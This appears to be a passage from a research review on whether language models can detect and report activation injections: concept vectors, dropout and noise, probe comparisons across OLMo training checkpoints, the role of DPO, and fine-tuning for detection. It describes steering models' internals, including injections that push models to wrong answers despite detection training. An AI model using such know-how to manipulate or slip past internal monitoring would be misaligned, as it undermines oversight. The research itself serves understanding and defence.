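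The researchers also identified attention heads that carry J-space contents from one token to another especially well. Switching off the top 1 percent of heads in the relevant layers reduced how often the model named an injected concept from 54 to 9 percent, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the top heads changed the model's top choice of next word at only 5 percent of positions. Like the rest of that experiment, this result is evidence about how a model names a concept but doesn't show how the model notices it.

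Content in the J-space may also go unspoken. When the researchers began an answer with an option that Claude had earlier rejected, the lens strongly showed the word "BUT", yet Claude still argued for the option in 88 percent of these cases. A concept missing from the lens readings may still be in the J-space, because the standard lens covers only concepts with a single-token name. The researchers also do not know what determines which content enters the J-space.

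### A detector connected to an answer

None of these circuits requires a second-order representation, meaning a state that represents the model's own processing as altered. In Gemma 3 27B, injecting "granite" activates geology features, which help suppress the gate features that promote "no". For Qwen, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise say that their results require only that a planted concept persist in the activations and that later layers read it. The heads in the localization task need only mark one token as different from the others.

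Any monitor inside a network would consist of simple parts, so the simplicity of these circuits' parts is not enough reason to dismiss them. Unlike a feature for geology, the gates in Gemma go quiet in response to many different concepts, so they lose much of the information about the particular concept and keep a more general signal that something is there. A state with the content "something has changed" would have to do roughly the same. Whether the gates have this content depends on what they respond to and what the rest of the model uses them for.

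Researchers could test what the gates respond to by injecting "granite" into a conversation about granite. If the gates track a mismatch between the activations and the text, the injection should reduce their activity less than it would in a conversation about something else. If it reduces their activity just as much, they are responding to strong content, whether or not it fits the conversation. The same model failed Singh and colleagues' three-way test, which already gives some reason to doubt that its reports depend on recognizing an internal change.

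So far, experiments have linked the gates only to what the model says when someone asks about an injected thought. To test whether the gates affect anything else, researchers could restore them during an injection and examine the model's other behavior. If the gates carry information about the model's state that it uses more widely, restoring them might make it more confident in an unrelated answer or less likely to check its work. Until researchers find such effects, the mechanism is better described as a detector connected to an answer.

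The J-space is a less clear case because words for mental acts sometimes appear in it. The Anthropic researchers say it is unclear whether J-space contents are higher-order representations or only first-order ones that the model can access more easily.

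## When in training the ability to report appears

Researchers call the ability to report planted changes "emergent" because nobody trained it directly. It could come from the transformer architecture, from next-token pretraining, or from post-training. Most developers release only finished models, so the best evidence comes from OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish the weights from every stage of training.

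### What a probe finds before the model can answer

Rubin and colleagues compare a probe's predictions with the model's answers at the same point in training. Each prompt lists nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and warns that someone may have altered the model's internal processing of one or more of them. The researchers add a vector to the activations at every word of one sentence and ask the model which sentence was affected. They take the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest logit as its answer. Half of the vectors are concept vectors and half are random directions. On the same trials, a linear probe predicts which sentence received the vector from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

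The table shows the results for OLMo 3 32B, with the probe at layer 24. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time.

| Point in training | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0 | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

After 1,000 of the 656,000 steps in the main stage of pretraining, or 8.4 billion tokens, the probe could already locate the altered sentence almost perfectly, while the model's answers were no better than chance. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it learned from 288 labeled trials and the model received no examples. A model this early in training may also be unable to answer any question of this kind.

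By the end of pretraining, the base model could usually name the sentence, so reporting a location does not require post-training. But 89.6 percent is a best case, because the researchers chose layer 0 and a strength of 4 after a wider search in which the released model answered best at that setting. An injection at layer 0, like other very early injections, may also work much like a strange word in the text. With the injection at layer 6, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent, although the probe still reached 83.1 percent. A score at one layer, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show how well a model can locate changes in general.

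### What an untrained network can do

The result for the untrained network is the most relevant to what probes can show. The probe found the altered sentence more than three times as often as guessing would, even though the network's weights are random and it has learned nothing about sentences, questions or itself.

Rubin and colleagues then removed the instructions and the question and tested three other networks with random weights. They added strong random vectors at layer 6 and trained probes on tokens after the list of sentences. The probes were right 31.5 percent of the time immediately after the list and 21.5 percent of the time 256 tokens later. Without the added vectors, they stayed around chance. When the researchers blocked attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, the difference in the later activations disappeared. So even an untrained transformer spreads traces of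 a disturbance through attention.

The probes had not learned a general rule for finding disturbances. When the researchers removed the sentence numbers from the text, the same probes' accuracy fell to about chance. Removing the numbers also shortened the text, which may have contributed to the drop.

A probe's success in locating a change in a trained network is not evidence that the model has access to information about its own processing, because a probe can also locate the change in an untrained network, which can't monitor anything. The early rise to 98.3 percent isn't evidence of such access either, because the model still answered at chance. That rise may just reflect better general processing of text, such as attention that keeps the sentences apart.

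A correct answer from the model is stronger evidence, but it is less impressive if a linear probe can easily recover the location, because the model then only has to connect that trace to the right digit. Rubin and colleagues argue that this need not involve broader access to the model's own computation. The connection does form during pretraining without anyone designing it, so "emergent" describes it well.

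### Locating noise that has no meaning

A concept vector can push a model toward related words. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this by using disturbances that have no meaning. Dropout sets some of the numbers in an activation to zero at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each. For an activation with entries h_i:

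- dropout: h_i → 0 with probability p, and otherwise h_i / (1 − p)
- Gaussian noise: h_i → h_i + ε_i, where ε_i is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The researchers applied one of these to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, but only at the tokens of one of two sentences, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and most reached 100 percent.

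To test whether the models picked the disturbed sentence only because it stood out, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked an ordinary question, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would be right half the time. Every model answered over 95 percent of these questions correctly across a range of disturbance strengths at which it could also locate disturbances. The models did not generally assign lower probabilities to the disturbed sentences, which counts against the idea that they were only spotting unlikely text.

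Fornasiere and colleagues also tested ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo. Accuracy at locating the disturbance stayed near chance for most of pretraining and rose in the last checkpoints. The model could answer the question about animals much earlier. This reduces the uncertainty in Rubin and colleagues' comparison, because it shows that a model can answer questions about sentences without being able to identify which one was disturbed. However, the researchers had chosen the disturbance strengths for the finished model, and these may not suit the earlier checkpoints.

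Two models also showed some ability to identify the type of disturbance. The researchers disturbed a single sentence and asked the model whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout", but its accuracy on both types rose with the strength of the disturbance. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it had no strong initial preference, and it correctly chose "jitter" for the strongest noise 86.7 percent of the time. Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar pattern. According to their developers' technical reports, neither model had encountered these disturbances in training.

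It is hard to explain how a model connects a new kind of disturbance to the right English word. Fornasiere and colleagues tried 50 control pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. But one of these pairs, "blanking" and "fuzzing", describes the disturbances about as well as "masking" and "jitter" do. If the models recognized what had happened to their activations, this pair should arguably have worked too.

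### Yes-or-no detection after post-training

However, the base version of Gemma 3 27B could not tell whether there was an injection at all. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, it claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 percent of trials without an injection and in about 40 percent of trials with one. The base models that Lindsey tested could not tell the two kinds of trial apart either.

The Gemma researchers traced the change in OLMo 3.1 32B to a stage of post-training called direct preference optimization (DPO). This stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. It minimizes

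loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, β is a constant and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls when the model raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

To find out which part of DPO matters, the researchers briefly trained the pre-DPO model on 5,000 pairs in several ways. They measured net detection, the rate at which the model claims to detect an injection when there is one minus the rate when there isn't.

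| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Net detection, in points |
|---|---|
| Official model before DPO | −11.5 |
| Official model after DPO | +9.8 |
| Brief DPO | +14.4 |
| Brief DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| Brief DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| Imitating the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| Brief DPO with preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| Brief DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

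The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter, since imitating the better answers alone had no such effect. The subject of the answers mattered much less, as pairs about mathematics alone raised net detection to 7.8 points and multilingual pairs alone raised it to 14.9. Detection therefore looks like a by-product of training for other purposes. The researchers did not identify what in post-training causes it. Brief DPO on Gemma's base model reached at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the official assistant.

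### Whether the tasks explain the conflict

Rubin et al. and Fornasiere et al. find an ability to report in base models, while *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds none. The difference in tasks explains most of this disagreement. Fornasiere et al. gave both tasks to one base version of OLMo, using the same kinds of disturbance. The model located the disturbed sentence almost perfectly, but it answered at chance when it saw only one sentence and had to say whether there had been a disturbance.

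A model can locate a disturbance by comparing the sentences in the prompt and picking the one that differs. When there is only one sentence, the model needs some standard for normal processing and has to turn a deviation from that standard into a "yes". Pretraining apparently provides what the model needs to compare sentences, but not the standard or the ability to report a deviation from it.

The two groups still disagree about what DPO does. A model's yes-or-no answers depend on its sensitivity, or how well its internal signal separates the two kinds of trial, and on its threshold for saying "yes". Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as

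d′ = z(rate of "yes" with a change) − z(rate of "yes" without one)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a model says "yes" in 80 percent of disturbed trials and 30 percent of undisturbed ones, and after further training the rates are 40 and 5 percent. Net detection has fallen from 50 to 35 points, but d′ is about 1.4 both times. The model separates the trials equally well and has become more reluctant to say "yes".

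Fornasiere and colleagues find this kind of change in OLMo. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. DPO then lowered its rate of "yes" answers without reducing its sensitivity. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by contrast, the model could detect injections only after DPO. A new threshold alone can't explain that result, because net detection, which has the same sign as d′, went from negative to positive.

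Injections can garble a model's text, and the grading counted garbled answers as failures to detect, which might explain part of the negative score. The studies also differ in their prompts and in the kind of change they made. An experiment could settle this by injecting concept vectors and noise into every OLMo checkpoint, using the same prompt throughout, and calculating from the logits how well "yes" separates the trials at any threshold.

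Post-training may also hide an ability that it helped to create. The Gemma researchers gave five finished assistants further training on about 1,000 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer affirmed having internal states and the rejected one denied it. This raised detection in most of the models and produced few false positives. Pairs that rewarded emotional language produced many more false positives, and pairs that rewarded tentative language had little effect. Learned denial therefore seems to suppress some correct reports.

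The gain was smallest in OLMo, and Fornasiere and colleagues explain its reluctance differently. After DPO, OLMo also said "yes" less often when asked whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. It had become more inclined to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had suggested a default "no" on unfamiliar questions as one possible reason why Qwen's signal faded before the output, and the coin result is some evidence of such a default in OLMo.

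### Training models to detect injections

Developers could also train the ability deliberately. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven assistants to report whether the researchers had injected a concept and to name it. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others.

| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Correct concept after |
|---|---|---|---|
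| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |

No model gave a false positive when nothing had been injected. Since the test concepts were new, the models had learned more than a list of vectors, but what they learned was narrow. Gemma 2 9B detected about 90 percent of vectors made with a logistic regression probe, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors for those concepts. It detected only 1 percent of vectors made from principal components, which pointed in other directions. It also answered "no" after random vectors of the same length were injected, partly because the training data labeled random vectors as trials without an injection. That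 answer is false as a report about the model's activations.

Learning to detect and report injections did not help the models resist them. When the researchers injected vectors that favored a wrong answer to a factual question, the fine-tuned models gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models did. Fine-tuning also did general damage. For example, Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent.

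In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained three Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had an injection. They had used a similar test earlier to avoid small models' bias toward answering "yes". The table shows averages over all the layers and injection strengths they tested, using concepts that were not in the training.

| Model | Location before (chance: 10%) | Location after | Strength comparison before (chance: 50%) | Strength comparison after |
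|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

The training did not include the strength comparison, in which the model picks the more strongly altered of two sentences. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the ability generalizes, mainly because another version of the training raised the 1B model's average score to 52.2 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The model reached 100 percent at its best combination of layer and strengths, so the training transferred to this task, but only under some conditions.

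The layers chosen for training also help explain why the smallest model gained more. During training, the researchers injected vectors at layers 0 to 15, which covers all of the 1B model but only half of the 8B model. The 8B model's averages include its later layers, which received no injections during training and where an injection has little room to affect the answer.

### What trained detection says about untrained models

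Success at reporting injections after fine-tuning does not show that a model could report them before. Fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights using thousands of labeled examples, so the ability may come from the training itself, just as a very flexible probe can learn a task from its own training data.

Some evidence suggests that training builds on mechanisms the model already has. In Gemma 2 9B, the layers after the injection gradually turn the effects of different concept vectors toward a shared direction, which the fine-tuned model uses to detect the injection. A simple linear formula predicts how the vectors change across these layers, and it works nearly as well in the original model. But the direction it predicts for the original model does not trigger a report in the fine-tuned one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirects an existing computation. However, any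 transformer has to carry changes forward through its layers, so the existing computation may not have been for detecting anything.

The single trained vector that improved Gemma 3 27B's reports is better evidence of an existing ability, because the vector carried no information about the injection. For heavier fine-tuning, training a very early checkpoint in the same way would be a useful control. If that checkpoint learned to detect injections just as well, the fine-tuning result would be little evidence of what the finished model could already do.

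A model can also become better at reporting on itself when it is trained on something else. In *Me, Myself, and π*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model became better at naming the learned word when asked what its first word would be, although they had never trained it on that question. It may simply have associated each question with a word. The researchers restricted its output to the 50 words used in training, so it might also have given the learned word if they had asked something else about the same question.

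### Whether larger models do better

Within a family, larger models often do better. Hahami and colleagues also compared untrained models at their best settings with five sentences, where guessing is right 20 percent of the time. Llama 1B was at or below chance, the 3B model reached about 65 percent and the 8B model about 88 percent. Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters scored about 85, 90 and 95 percent on one version of the strength comparison. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training, the larger Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models also beat the smaller ones.

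These comparisons have weaknesses. Before any training, the 3B and 8B Llama models both reached 100 percent on the ten-sentence test at their best setting, which leaves no difference between them. Those scores are also hard to reconcile with the models' lower scores on five sentences. Hahami and colleagues also added vectors of the same length to every model, so the disturbance was proportionally larger in models with shorter activations.

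Across model families, size predicts poorly whether a model can report on its internal states. After the same training, Gemma 2 9B detected more injections than Llama 3 70B. Qwen3-32B could tell dropout from noise without examples, but Gemma 4 31B and the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS showed no such pattern. Numeric ratings of a model's own state did not become more specific with size either. Among the Claude models Lindsey tested, capability was only weakly related to detection when the two best models were excluded.

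Post-training probably accounts for much of this variation. OLMo 3.1 32B went from negative to positive net detection with no change in size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to compare models of different sizes that had the same pretraining data and post-training, using injections matched by how much they disrupt each model's ordinary answers.
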